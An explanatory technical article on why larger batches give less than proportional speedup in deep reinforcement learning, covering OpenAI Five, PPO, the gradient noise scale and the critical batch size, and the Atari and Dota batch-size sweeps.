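# Batch size and training speed in large-scale deep reinforcement learning: why more parallel compute gives less than proportional speedup

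## Batches, parallel compute and how a speedup is measured

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network acts, for example by playing a game, controlling a simulation or writing an answer, and a training program adjusts it to make high-scoring actions more likely. The experience used for each adjustment is called a batch. A larger batch makes the adjustment more reliable, and many machines can gather and process experience in parallel, so a developer with more hardware can use a larger batch to try to finish training sooner. Past some point, the speedup is smaller than the increase in hardware. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that increasing the batch size eightfold made their game-playing agent reach a given skill level only about 2.5 times faster.

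### A game-playing agent

That agent, OpenAI Five, is the running example here. Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at it in April 2019. About seven times per second of play, its network received some 16,000 numbers describing the visible part of the game and assigned a probability to each available action. The program then chose one at random according to those probabilities. This mapping from past observations to probabilities over actions is called the policy. OpenAI Five's policy was a network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

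The reward is the score that the agent is trained to increase. Winning is the final goal, but a win comes only after roughly 20,000 decisions, so it gives the agent little information to learn from. OpenAI's engineers therefore also rewarded things that human players track, such as wealth and kills. In a 2018 post on the project, OpenAI described an experiment on the simpler one-against-one game in which the agent learned about ten times more slowly when the reward depended only on winning or losing.

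A rollout is a period of experience generated by the current policy. In the earliest rollouts, OpenAI's heroes wandered aimlessly, but occasionally one did something that received a reward. The training program uses many rollouts to compute a gradient, which contains one number per parameter, each estimating how a small change in that parameter would affect the expected reward. An update then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction of the gradient. The new policy generates more rollouts, and the cycle repeats. After several days of training, the heroes had learned basic human strategies.

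Each update starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so extra machines can make each update better or quicker to compute, but they cannot run successive updates simultaneously. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) point out in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* that a training run that does not parallelize well enough may take too long to be feasible, however much total computation its developers have.

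### Policy gradients, PPO and value-based learning

Policy-gradient methods derive the gradient from the actions the agent took. For each action the program estimates an advantage, meaning how much better things went afterwards than the agent's usual prospects in that situation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the standard estimate, which in simplified notation is

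g = average over the batch of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, A is the estimated advantage, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. Each action contributes a move in this direction if its advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if its advantage is negative.

Any single term in the average can be misleading. For example, a hero may blunder just before a teammate wins the fight, and the blunder then gets some of the credit. These errors largely cancel over thousands of games. If the samples are independent, the variance of the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to the batch size, which is the whole statistical case for large batches. But once the variance is so low that two random batches give nearly the same gradient, doubling the batch barely improves the update. This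 happens roughly at the critical batch size, which the next section derives.

Nothing in the formula stops an update from going too far, and Schulman and colleagues found that repeated optimization on the same experience often led to destructively large changes. Their remedy, proximal policy optimization or PPO, compares the new policy with the one that generated the experience. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old. PPO maximizes the average of

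min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r between the two bounds and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Suppose the old policy took some action 10% of the time and the action turned out well. Raising its probability to 12% improves the objective, and raising it further earns nothing more. The minimum makes the rule one-sided, so that a change in probability which worsens the objective still counts in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random play gets 0 and the best result 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random. A larger batch makes the direction of an update more trustworthy, but it does not by itself loosen this limit on distance.

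PPO alternates between playing and learning. Copies of the agent play for a fixed number of time steps. The program then pools their experience and makes several passes over it in smaller portions, and the copies play again with the new policy. Researchers sometimes call the pool a "batch" and sometimes use the word for the smaller portion. Here batch size means the amount of experience averaged into one update.

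Value-based methods instead train a network to estimate how much future reward each action would bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained such a network to play seven Atari games from screen pixels in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Value-based methods can learn from play collected at any point in training. Policy-gradient methods are on-policy, which OpenAI's tutorial *Welcome to Spinning Up in Deep RL!* explains means that each update requires data from the current policy. PPO relaxes that requirement only slightly. A value-based learner can therefore fill a bigger batch from stored experience, while PPO needs more new play. *Part 2* of the tutorial says that value-based methods need much less experience when they work, but tend to be less stable.

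### Many machines, one update

The usual way to use more hardware for each update is data parallelism. Several processors each compute a gradient on their own share of the examples, and the system combines the results into one update (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*). In OpenAI Five, each optimizer GPU (a graphics processor assigned to computing gradients) handled 120 samples of 16 time steps each. At the project's peak, 1,536 of these GPUs averaged their gradients before each parameter update, so the effective batch size was 120 × 16 × 1,536, or 2,949,120 time steps.

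When training an image classifier, the pictures are already on disk, so doubling the batch mainly requires twice as many processors to compute gradients. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to generate the data by playing. When Berner and colleagues doubled the batch, they needed twice as many optimizer GPUs, twice as many rollout machines to run the game, and twice as many GPUs to choose the heroes' actions. Playing the game added a lot of hardware. In mid-2018 the system ran on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, and it processed about sixty batches a minute, each containing a million observations.

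A developer could try to use fewer rollout machines by reusing each sample several times. Berner and colleagues tested this and found that using the same data even two or three times could halve the speed of learning, while using it eight times might prevent the agent from ever becoming competent. So for an on-policy learner of this type, a larger batch requires more compute both to generate samples and to train on them.

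### Speedup to a threshold

To say how much a larger batch helps, one has to fix a level of performance and count how long each run takes to get there. Berner and colleagues used TrueSkill, a rating computed from game results, on which random play scores 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins 80% of the time. Their definition is

speedup(T) = versions for the baseline to first reach TrueSkill T ÷ versions for the experiment to first reach TrueSkill T

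A version is a set of parameters that the optimizers publish every 32 updates, so the speedup is in effect a ratio of updates. A speedup has to be quoted with its threshold, because the same two runs may differ by a factor of 1.5 in reaching a low rating and by a factor of 3 in reaching a high one.

The natural baseline is linear speedup, where doubling the parallel compute halves the time to reach the threshold. The developer gets the result sooner for the same total compute. Any smaller speedup is sublinear and uses more total compute. In an invented example, a team trains an agent to a chosen rating on 100 machines in 20 days. It then starts again with four times the machines and four times the batch size, and reaches the same rating in half the time, using twice the total compute.

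| | Baseline | Four times the machines, if speedup were linear | Four times the machines, as it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| Time steps per update | 100,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Updates to target | 10,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Time steps to target | 1 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Days to target | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Machine-days | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

The speedup is 2, and the team has used twice as much total compute. In general, using k times the parallel compute for a speedup of s multiplies total compute by k/s, provided each update takes as long as before. Whether the extra compute is worthwhile depends on how much the team values saving ten days.

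### Updates, samples and hours

In the invented example, the number of updates and the number of days fell together because each update took equally long. In real runs the time per update can vary, and papers differ in which of three quantities they report. Updates to target (S) count the steps that must happen one after another. Samples to target (E) count all the experience consumed, so at a fixed batch size B, E = B × S. Wall-clock time is S multiplied by the average time per update.

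Shallue and colleagues counted updates because the number does not depend on hardware. They noted that it can also be used to compare training times if extra processors absorb the larger batch and communication between them takes almost no time, since each update then takes equally long at any batch size. OpenAI's Dota system came fairly close to meeting the communication condition, according to its 2018 post, because the GPUs could exchange gradients largely while they were computing. The number of samples is a better measure of total computation when each sample takes about the same amount of computation.

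A recent experiment with a language model shows how far the three can diverge. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, where a sample is one written answer, and recorded what it took to reach about 77% on questions from the AIME competition. They kept the hardware fixed and adjusted the learning rate, the size of each step, to the batch.

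| Answers per update | Updates to target | Answers to target | Hours to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

The largest batch gave a twentyfold speedup over the smallest when measured in updates, but it used 60% more answers and took two hours longer. The batch in the middle row took less time than the smallest even though it used no fewer answers, because the same machines generate text more efficiently when they produce many answers at once. These counts are coarse because the team evaluated the model only at intervals, but no plausible correction would make the largest batch finish sooner than the smallest.

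Hardware throughput, the amount of experience processed per second, can grow almost in proportion to the number of GPUs while the agent learns less from each time step. In the tests of *Cleanba* (2023), a platform for distributed reinforcement learning, time steps per second grew at 93% of the ideal rate up to 128 GPUs. Larger batches reached a given score faster, but small batches made better use of each sample, and the benefit of going to 128 GPUs was limited.

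### Speed at a fixed target, and performance from a larger budget

Speedup measures how much sooner training reaches a fixed target when more compute runs in parallel. It does not measure how much better the agent becomes when the total training budget grows. The two are easy to confuse because people describe both as having diminishing returns. In the Dota result, 2.5 is the ratio of training durations when one run uses eight times the compute of the other and both are compared at the same skill.

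McCandlish and colleagues plotted the distinction as a set of curves for the Atari game Breakout. Each curve shows the combinations of training time and total compute that reach one level of performance. Changing the batch size means moving along a curve, and a speedup measures that movement. Reaching a higher score means moving to another curve, and the distance between curves depends on how hard it is to improve from one score to the next.

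Suppose the invented team runs its 400 machines for 20 days instead of 10. That uses 8,000 machine-days, four times as many as the baseline. If the speedup stays at 2, the team's agent is now as good as the baseline agent would be after 40 days. But the speedup doesn't show how much better the baseline agent would be after 40 days than after 20. It might be vastly better, or the learning curve might have gone flat.

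Conversely, a performance gain from more total compute does not show that adding machines would speed up training proportionally. Suppose a study finds that ten times the total compute reliably adds 20 rating points, using runs that lasted ten times as long. To gain those points by the original deadline, a developer would need ten times the machines and a linear speedup, which the study did not measure. Extra compute can also go into a larger network, as part of OpenAI Five's did. Some of the performance gain then comes from network size, which the batch-size comparison deliberately holds fixed.

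## The theory of gradient noise and the critical batch size

A more accurate gradient is worth the extra compute only if it speeds up training. McCandlish and colleagues derived the speedup for a single update, then added up the effect over a whole run. Their model predicts nearly linear speedup up to a certain batch size and very little further speedup beyond it. That batch size can be estimated from one training run.

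### One update with a noisy gradient

Write θ for the network's parameters and L(θ) for the loss, a number that training tries to lower. In reinforcement learning the loss is the policy-gradient objective with its sign reversed, so a lower loss means a higher expected reward. The true gradient G is what the program would compute from unlimited experience. From a batch of B samples it gets only an estimate, G_est, which is right on average but scatters around G. For independent samples,

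covariance of G_est = Σ / B

where Σ is a matrix describing how much the gradient varies from one sample to the next.

How much does a step lower the loss? For a step of size ε against some direction V, a second-order expansion gives

L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − ε GᵀV + ½ ε² VᵀHV

The term GᵀV is the slope of the loss along V. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and VᵀHV measures how sharply the loss curves upward along V. A short step down the slope reduces the loss, but the curvature cancels that reduction if the step is too long.

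The program steps along G_est because it does not know G. Putting G_est in place of V and averaging over all the batches it might have drawn gives

expected loss ≈ L(θ) − ε |G|² + ½ ε² ( GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B )

Here tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so tr(HΣ) adds up the noise in all directions, weighted by curvature. The batch size appears only in this last term. Errors in the gradient cancel in the slope term, where they lower the loss as often as they raise it, but not in the curvature term, because straying to either side of a valley raises the loss.

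That cost grows with the square of the step size, so a small batch forces short steps. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best step size:

ε_best = ε_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

with ε_max = |G|² / GᵀHG, the best step for an exact gradient, and

B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

This ratio is the gradient noise scale. Substituting the best step back into the expected loss gives the central result:

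progress per update = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

where ΔL_max = ½ |G|⁴ / GᵀHG is the progress that an exact gradient would allow. At one hundredth of the noise scale, doubling the batch raises progress per update by 98%. At the noise scale itself, an update already makes half the maximum progress, so no batch, however large, can do more than double it. At ten times the noise scale another doubling adds less than 5%.

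Most of the benefit of a larger batch comes from the longer step it allows. If a team enlarges the batch but leaves the learning rate alone, it only reduces the progress lost to noise at the old, short step.

### The simplified noise scale and its measurement

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, which for OpenAI Five's 159 million would mean about 25 quadrillion entries. McCandlish and colleagues therefore mostly used a cruder quantity. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would cancel from the ratio and leave

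B_simple = tr(Σ) / |G|²

The simplified noise scale is the total variance of a single sample's gradient divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. It equals the batch size at which the typical error in the estimated gradient is as long as the true gradient. For example, suppose a network has one parameter, a true gradient of 0.1, and single-sample gradients with a standard deviation of 1. The noise scale is then 1/0.01, or 100, and averaging 100 samples reduces the typical error to 0.1, the size of the true gradient.

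Neither tr(Σ) nor |G|² is directly visible, but noise makes gradient estimates longer on average, by an amount that depends on the batch:

average of |G_est|² = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

Measuring the squared length at two batch sizes gives two equations for the two unknowns:

tr(Σ) ≈ ( |G_small|² − |G_big|² ) / ( 1/B_small − 1/B_big )

|G|² ≈ ( B_big |G_big|² − B_small |G_small|² ) / ( B_big − B_small )

Suppose the average squared length of the gradient estimate is 0.11 with batches of 1,000 samples and 0.02 with batches of 10,000. Then tr(Σ) is 100, |G|² is 0.01, and the noise scale is 10,000 samples.

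In data-parallel training, the measurement takes almost no extra compute, because the program only has to record the length of each GPU's own gradient (the small batch) and of their average (the big batch). A single measurement is very noisy, since |G|² comes from subtracting two similar numbers, so McCandlish and colleagues kept moving averages of the two estimates and divided one average by the other. For a given number of samples, a smaller B_small makes the estimate more precise, while B_big has no effect on precision, according to *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024).

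### The trade-off between updates and samples

Let S_min be the number of updates that a run with exact gradients would need to reach some target. A run with batch size B makes only 1/(1 + B_noise/B) as much progress per update, so it needs proportionally more of them. If the noise scale stays constant, then

S = S_min (1 + B_noise/B)

and, since samples are batch size times updates,

E = S_min (B + B_noise)

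As the batch shrinks, the number of samples falls towards a minimum, E_min = S_min × B_noise.

In practice the noise scale changes during a run. McCandlish and colleagues allowed for this by adding up the same expressions over the whole run, and the result keeps its form, with an average of the noise scale in place of the constant. That average equals E_min / S_min, and this ratio is their definition of the critical batch size, B_crit. The two useful formulas are then

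S = S_min (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min (1 + B/B_crit)

Subtracting 1 from S/S_min leaves B_crit/B, and subtracting 1 from E/E_min leaves B/B_crit. Their product is 1, which is the equation of the trade-off curve:

(S/S_min − 1) (E/E_min − 1) = 1

| Batch size | Updates, relative to the minimum | Samples, relative to the minimum | Speedup from making this batch eight times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of B_crit | 11 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
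| B_crit | 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Ten times B_crit | 1.1 | 11 | 1.09 |

Even starting from a tenth of the critical batch size, B_crit, an eightfold increase in batch size gives well under an eightfold speedup, because it raises the batch size to 80% of B_crit. Returns diminish gradually, so training faster with larger batches requires extra samples long before the batch size reaches B_crit.

The hypothetical team in the previous section quadrupled its batch from 100,000 to 400,000 time steps and halved its updates from 10,000 to 5,000. Those numbers fit the curve with a critical batch size of 200,000 time steps and a minimum of about 3,300 updates. At the team's 500 updates a day, that minimum takes nearly seven days, and the agent could not reach its rating sooner however large the batch.

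B_crit is an average over the training run, so it depends on the performance target as well as the task. If the noise scale rises during training, a higher target has a larger critical batch size, and a fixed batch is too large at the start and too small at the end. McCandlish and colleagues showed that the batch size should ideally grow in proportion to the square root of the noise scale. They predicted that this would give a gain of only about 4% for a classifier of house-number photographs, although some of their test runs did better.

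### How well the noise scale predicts the critical batch size

Measuring B_crit directly takes many training runs, while measuring the noise scale takes only one. To measure B_crit, McCandlish and colleagues trained each system at many batch sizes and searched for the best learning rate at each. For each performance goal, they took the run that reached it soonest at each batch size, and fitted the trade-off curve to the numbers of updates and samples those runs used.

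Across the tasks tested, the noise scale and the critical batch size agreed to within roughly a factor of ten, while ranging over six orders of magnitude. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the noise scale averaged 30,000 images and the critical batch size was 15,000. The worst match was for an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, with a noise scale of 2 and a critical batch size of 40. The paper offers no explanation for why the ratio varied. With errors of this size, a developer can use the noise scale to judge whether the critical batch size is in the thousands or millions of samples, but not whether the next doubling of the batch will be worthwhile.

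Newer measurements give broadly similar results. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) released noise measurements from 433 training runs on image classification, text prediction and image generation. The noise scale followed the critical batch size as training progressed, but tended to overestimate it for classification and underestimate it for the two generative tasks.

Part of the disagreement arises because studies define the critical batch size differently, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Aach and colleagues allowed only a 20% overhead before calling a batch critical, and on the curve above a run uses 20% more samples than the minimum at one fifth of B_crit. When they switched to the original 50% efficiency threshold, most of the gap for classification disappeared. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reported that the noise scale was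 too low by several orders of magnitude for language models, but it used a third criterion, whether training with the larger batch could recover the same loss.

### Why reinforcement learning should have noisy gradients

McCandlish and colleagues expected complex reinforcement-learning tasks to have larger noise scales than other tasks. The environment is random, so the same action in the same situation can turn out well one time and badly the next. It is also hard to work out which of many earlier actions earned a reward, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. For example, a hero's blunder can be credited along with the good moves when the fight is won.

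Sparse rewards make gradient noise worse. In a simplified case where a rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance of the reward divided by its squared mean is (1 − p)/p. This ratio is 1 when half the rollouts succeed, 99 when one in a hundred does, and 9,999 when one in ten thousand does.

Long horizons, meaning episodes with many actions, can also raise the noise scale. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) analysed episodes that end in a single reward between 0 and 1. The gradient from such an episode is the reward times a sum of H terms, one for each action. The variances of the terms add up, so the total variance can grow in proportion to H. If the mean gradient does not shrink as episodes get longer, the noise scale can grow at most in proportion to H.

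They then measured the noise scale on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah, using an estimator that gives every action in an episode the same credit. As episodes lengthened from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale rose from 13 to 533 episodes in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. The increase is far steeper when counted in time steps. In HalfCheetah, it was from 720 to about 800,000. HalfCheetah, the more complex body to control, had a noise scale 4 to 11 times that of Pendulum at every episode length. The networks were small, and each measurement used the policies from only three training runs, but the results go in the direction McCandlish and colleagues had predicted.

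To assign credit to individual actions, PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses the predictions to calculate a separate advantage for each action. In the same experiments, HalfCheetah gradients computed with a critic had a lower noise scale than those computed without one in 66 of 90 comparisons. A developer can thus reduce the noise by assigning credit better, as well as by collecting more experience.

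Harder tasks should have noisier gradients outside reinforcement learning too, because their samples have less in common and so produce gradients that point in more varied directions. The noise scale averaged 900 images for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, compared with 30,000 for ImageNet. Among games, the critical batch size ranged from hundreds or thousands of frames in Atari to millions in one-on-one Dota.

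The noise scale should also rise during training. A network first learns the patterns common to most samples, which leaves those that appear in only a few. As the network approaches a good solution, |G|² shrinks while the variance stays roughly constant. For ImageNet, the noise scale started at 4,000 and averaged 30,000 over the run. It also grew in five-on-five Dota.

Network size should matter much less. Both tr(Σ) and |G|² are sums over all the parameters, so the number of parameters roughly cancels in their ratio. McCandlish and colleagues found this for language models compared at equal loss, and Aach and colleagues confirmed it for newer architectures. Larger networks still end up with larger noise scales because they reach a lower loss.

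### Where the assumptions may fail

The derivation assumes that each step is chosen to lower the loss as much as possible immediately, which is a poor way to train. McCandlish and colleagues report that with a near-exact gradient and the best possible step each time, the loss drops sharply at first, but then the steps shrink and progress nearly stops. In ordinary runs with a fixed learning rate, they found that updates settled at about twice the locally best length. Under the quadratic formula, a step of exactly twice the best length makes no progress, yet these networks kept improving, probably because the parameters bounce between the steep walls of a valley while drifting slowly along its floor. The formula for progress per update therefore can't be literally right. McCandlish and colleagues make the weaker claim that it still gives the relative speed of different batch sizes, based on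 the trade-off curve fitting most of their runs.

Such a valley is poorly conditioned, meaning that its curvature differs greatly between directions. Poor conditioning undermines the simplified noise scale in particular, because cancelling H required equal curvature in every direction. On the house-number classifier trained with plain gradient descent, the full noise scale, which includes curvature, predicted the critical batch size better than the simplified one. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) objects more fundamentally to using any single number, because it hides that directions with different ratios of curvature to noise can need different rules for adjusting training to the batch size. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers commonly use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. *Adaptive Batch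 Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) constructs separate noise scales for optimizers that do not step along the raw gradient.

#### Learning rates

The model assumes that each batch size is used with its best learning rate. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch size in their experiments on AIME problems, training took 50–67% as many updates as before if they also raised the learning rate, and 75–83% as many if they did not. Experiments that change the batch size without retuning the learning rate can therefore show diminishing returns unrelated to the noise scale.

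The learning rate also affects the measured noise scale. If the rate is too low, the parameters settle near the bottom of the loss valley, where the gradient is small and the ratio of noise to gradient is high. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the learning rate by a factor of 16 in the middle of a run, the noise scale rose about sixteenfold and stayed high until they restored the rate. A noise scale measured in a badly tuned run may therefore reflect the tuning more than the task.

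Tuning the learning rate separately for every batch size takes a lot of compute, so many teams instead raise it with the square root of the batch size. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) worked out how this changes the theory. The rule keeps the average movement per sample constant, but a larger batch takes fewer, longer steps, which lose more progress to curvature. The number of samples needed still follows the form E_min(1 + B/B*), but the turning point B* now depends on the learning rate. In their language-model runs, which took eight updates per round of generated answers, B* fell from about 9,000 answers per round to about 2,000 as the base learning rate rose tenfold. All of these values were far below the measured noise scale, so the curve can keep its usual shape even when the noise scale does not predict where it bends.

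#### Errors that averaging does not remove

A larger batch removes random error but not bias. The original model takes the gradient estimate to be right on average, while a critic's predictions are always somewhat wrong, and errors they cause may be shared by every sample. Wei and colleagues measured accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way. It is approximately

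c / √(1 + B_simple/B)

where c is the cosine for an unlimited batch. With an unbiased estimator c is 1. With a biased one it is lower, and extra samples only make the program more certain of a slightly wrong direction. This is the price of the critic's lower noise.

Samples in reinforcement learning are not independent. Consecutive time steps of a game are nearly alike, and OpenAI Five's samples came in runs of 16. If any two steps in such a run had a correlation of 0.5, the run would carry about as much information as two independent steps. This correlation alone would raise the critical batch size, measured in time steps, but would not change the shape of the curve, because adding more games would still reduce the variance as 1/B. Correlation between games is more serious. If all the games in a batch feature the same opponent with the same weakness, part of the error is common to all of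 them, and averaging over more such games does not remove it.

Li and colleagues raise the possibility of such residual noise for language models, but the basic model can explain their measurements without it. In their AIME runs, the length of the gradient fell almost as 1/√B up to 8,192 answers and then flattened. Going from 16,384 answers to 32,768 reduced it to 0.82 of its former length, where independent noise alone would have given 0.71. The basic model predicts flattening once the noise has shrunk enough for the true gradient to contribute noticeably to the measured length. Putting the lengths at those two batch sizes into the two-batch formula gives a noise scale of roughly 30,000 answers. The numbers of answers needed to reach the target at their smallest and largest tabulated batch sizes imply a critical batch size of about 50,000. Both figures are rough, since the lengths are medians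 from separate runs and the team evaluated its models only at intervals, but they are close enough to be consistent with the basic model.

#### Data that changes with the policy

The derivation assumes that the data distribution stays fixed, as it does when training an image classifier. A game-playing agent changes its data whenever it changes its behaviour, a problem that McCandlish and colleagues mention only briefly. A large batch speeds up training by allowing a longer step, but its data come from situations the old policy reached. A long enough step produces a policy that reaches different situations, about which even a perfect gradient contains little information. PPO's clipping is designed to prevent such steps, so the limit on step length may stop larger batches from helping before the batch size reaches the noise scale.

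More samples from the current policy also do not show what a different policy would find. If the heroes never try a strategy, a batch ten times the size may still contain no example of it, while several smaller updates might change their behaviour enough to find it. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) uses a similar idea. It increases the batch size as the policy's behaviour changes more slowly, on the hypothesis that large batches become useful once learning is nearly stationary.

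The theory has the least support for value-based methods, which learn from stored experience collected by many earlier policies. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) estimated the noise scale from gradients at batches of 64 and 1,024 samples and found little correlation between this estimate and the batch size that worked best.

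## Tests on Atari and one-on-one Dota with tuned learning rates

If the theory is right, runs that reach the same score with different batch sizes should fall on a single hyperbola when their updates are plotted against their samples. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues tested this on seven Atari games and a one-on-one version of Dota, tuning the learning rate separately at each batch size.

### Design of the sweeps

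The Atari games were Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The agents learned with A2C, an actor-critic method, which trains a critic alongside the policy, or actor. A2C makes one update from each batch of new play and has no clipping. Each copy of the game advanced five time steps between updates, so the researchers changed the batch size by changing the number of copies, with 80 copies giving a batch of 400 frames. At the start of training they moved each copy forward by a random number of steps, up to 500, so that the copies did not all show the same opening.

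In one-on-one Dota, two heroes with a fixed set of abilities fight in a small part of the map. The agents trained with PPO on OpenAI's existing Dota system, and the researchers varied only the batch size and learning rate. The targets were TrueSkill ratings, on a different scale from those in the later OpenAI Five paper. The best agents reached the level of top professionals.

For each task, the researchers first ran a coarse search over batch sizes and learning rates to find a plausible range. They then tried a finer grid of learning rates at every batch size, centred on values from a formula suggested by the theory, and widened the grid if the best value lay at its edge. Without this widening, the search could have favoured the theory's predictions.

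Scores fluctuate during training, so a run may cross a target score several times. The researchers therefore smoothed the scores with a moving average before identifying which run reached each target fastest. They chose the amount of smoothing by hand and acknowledge that it can noticeably affect the results.

### Measured critical batch sizes

| Frames per update | Critical batch size, start of training | Critical batch size, average | Noise scale, start of training | Noise scale, average |
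|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, range over seven games | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
| One-on-one Dota | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |

McCandlish and colleagues label the later critical batch sizes inconsistently, as averages in the column heading and as end-of-run values in the caption. Their description of the method suggests that the values are averages.

The hyperbola generally fitted the Atari results well. It implies that extra machines help much more in some games than in others. Going from 100 to 800 frames per update gives a speedup of about 3.3 if the critical batch size is 400, and about 7.4 if it is 8,000.

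The fits were noisy for some games, such as Pong, because the researchers did not average over several random seeds. Runs with identical settings can learn at different speeds by chance, so taking the fastest of several single runs favours the lucky ones. In some games, such as Beam Rider, the points also deviated consistently from the curve at very small batch sizes. McCandlish and colleagues suggest that small batches may be more sensitive to settings they did not tune, such as momentum, which carries part of each update into the next.

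The noise scale was a rougher guide than the fitted curve. On Atari it comfortably met the order-of-magnitude standard, since both ends of the range for the average noise scale were 2.5 times the corresponding critical batch sizes. On Dota it was borderline, at twice the critical batch size at the start of training but only a tenth of it on average. The critical batch size had grown sixtyfold, while the noise scale had grown only threefold.

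An error of this size matters when deciding how many machines to use. Suppose a team trains the Dota agent with 300,000 frames per update and considers a batch eight times as large. The team would expect a 1.8-fold speedup if it used the noise scale of 300,000 as the critical batch size, but a 4.9-fold speedup if it used the critical batch size from the sweep.

The noise scale correctly indicated that Dota could use far larger batches than Atari. In its summary of the work, *How AI training scales* (2018), OpenAI predicted more generally that increasingly large batches would become useful because complex tasks tend to have noisier gradients. The reinforcement-learning sweeps give this only limited support. They cover two kinds of game trained with different algorithms, so the difference in critical batch size may not be entirely due to the difficulty of the games. The team did not have the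 resources to run the same sweep for five-on-five Dota.

### Settings that must change with the batch size

Below the critical batch size, doubling the batch should halve the number of updates needed and leave the number of samples unchanged, but only if other settings change too. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) calls an algorithm batch size-invariant if adjusting its other settings can largely compensate for a change in batch size, so that the agent learns about as much from each sample as before.

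Plain gradient descent has this property when the learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size. Two updates on n samples each and one update on all 2n samples at twice the learning rate both add up 2n gradients with the same weights. The only difference is that the large update computes the second half of the gradients before the first half has changed the parameters. If the batch is well below the critical size, one update changes the parameters so little that this hardly matters.

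Adam needs a smaller learning-rate adjustment than plain gradient descent because it divides each parameter's gradient by the recent root-mean-square size of that gradient. For small batches, this size is mostly noise, which shrinks as 1/√B, where B is the batch size. If the batch grows fourfold, the divisor halves, which automatically doubles the effective learning rate. Doubling the learning-rate setting as well gives the fourfold increase that plain gradient descent would need. Adam's learning rate should therefore scale with the square root of the batch size.

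Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived the square-root rule from a continuous-time approximation of Adam and of RMSProp, a related optimizer, and confirmed it on vision and language tasks. But in the earlier sweeps by McCandlish and colleagues, the best learning rate for these two optimizers rose as a power of the batch size, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1 depending on the task, and then levelled off. They suggested that Adam's running average of gradient sizes may respond too slowly for the square-root rule to hold exactly.

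### The two jobs of PPO's old policy

Adjusting the learning rate is not enough for PPO. Its objective compares the new policy with an old one, and Hilton and colleagues noticed that the old policy has two uses. The first is to correct for data generated by a slightly different policy, which requires that policy's probabilities. The second is to limit how fast the policy changes by keeping the new policy close to an anchor. The anchor, however, can be any recent policy.

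For both jobs, ordinary PPO uses the policy that collected the current pool of experience, and it replaces that policy with each new pool. Suppose a pool contains 65,536 time steps and the clipping parameter is 0.2. Once the probability of a good action has risen 20% above its old value, raising it further doesn't improve the objective until the next pool. If the developer quadruples the parallel compute and the pool grows to 262,144 time steps, the same 20% limit applies to four times as much experience. The agent may then learn less per time step, even if the gradients are still noisy enough for a larger batch to help.

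Hilton and colleagues separated the two jobs by changing the objective to the average of

(π_anchor / π_play) × min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ), with r = π / π_anchor

Here π is the probability of the action under the new policy, π_play is its probability under the policy that played, and π_anchor is its probability under the anchor policy. When the anchor is the policy that played, the first factor is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary PPO.

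Ideally the anchor would be the policy from a fixed number of time steps ago, but keeping a copy of the network from every update takes too much memory. PPO-EWMA, their modified algorithm, instead keeps one exponentially weighted moving average of the network's parameters, in which older versions count for less and less. A decay rate β controls the average age of the versions in it:

average age in updates = 1/(1 − β) − 1

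The anchor's average age is 8 updates by default. If each update uses four times as many time steps, reducing the average age to 2 updates keeps the anchor the same age in time steps, and the limit on policy change stays equally strict per sample.

| Setting | Adjustment when the batch grows k times |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, plain gradient descent | Multiply by k |
| Learning rate, Adam | Multiply by √k |
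| Average age of the anchor, in updates | Divide by k |
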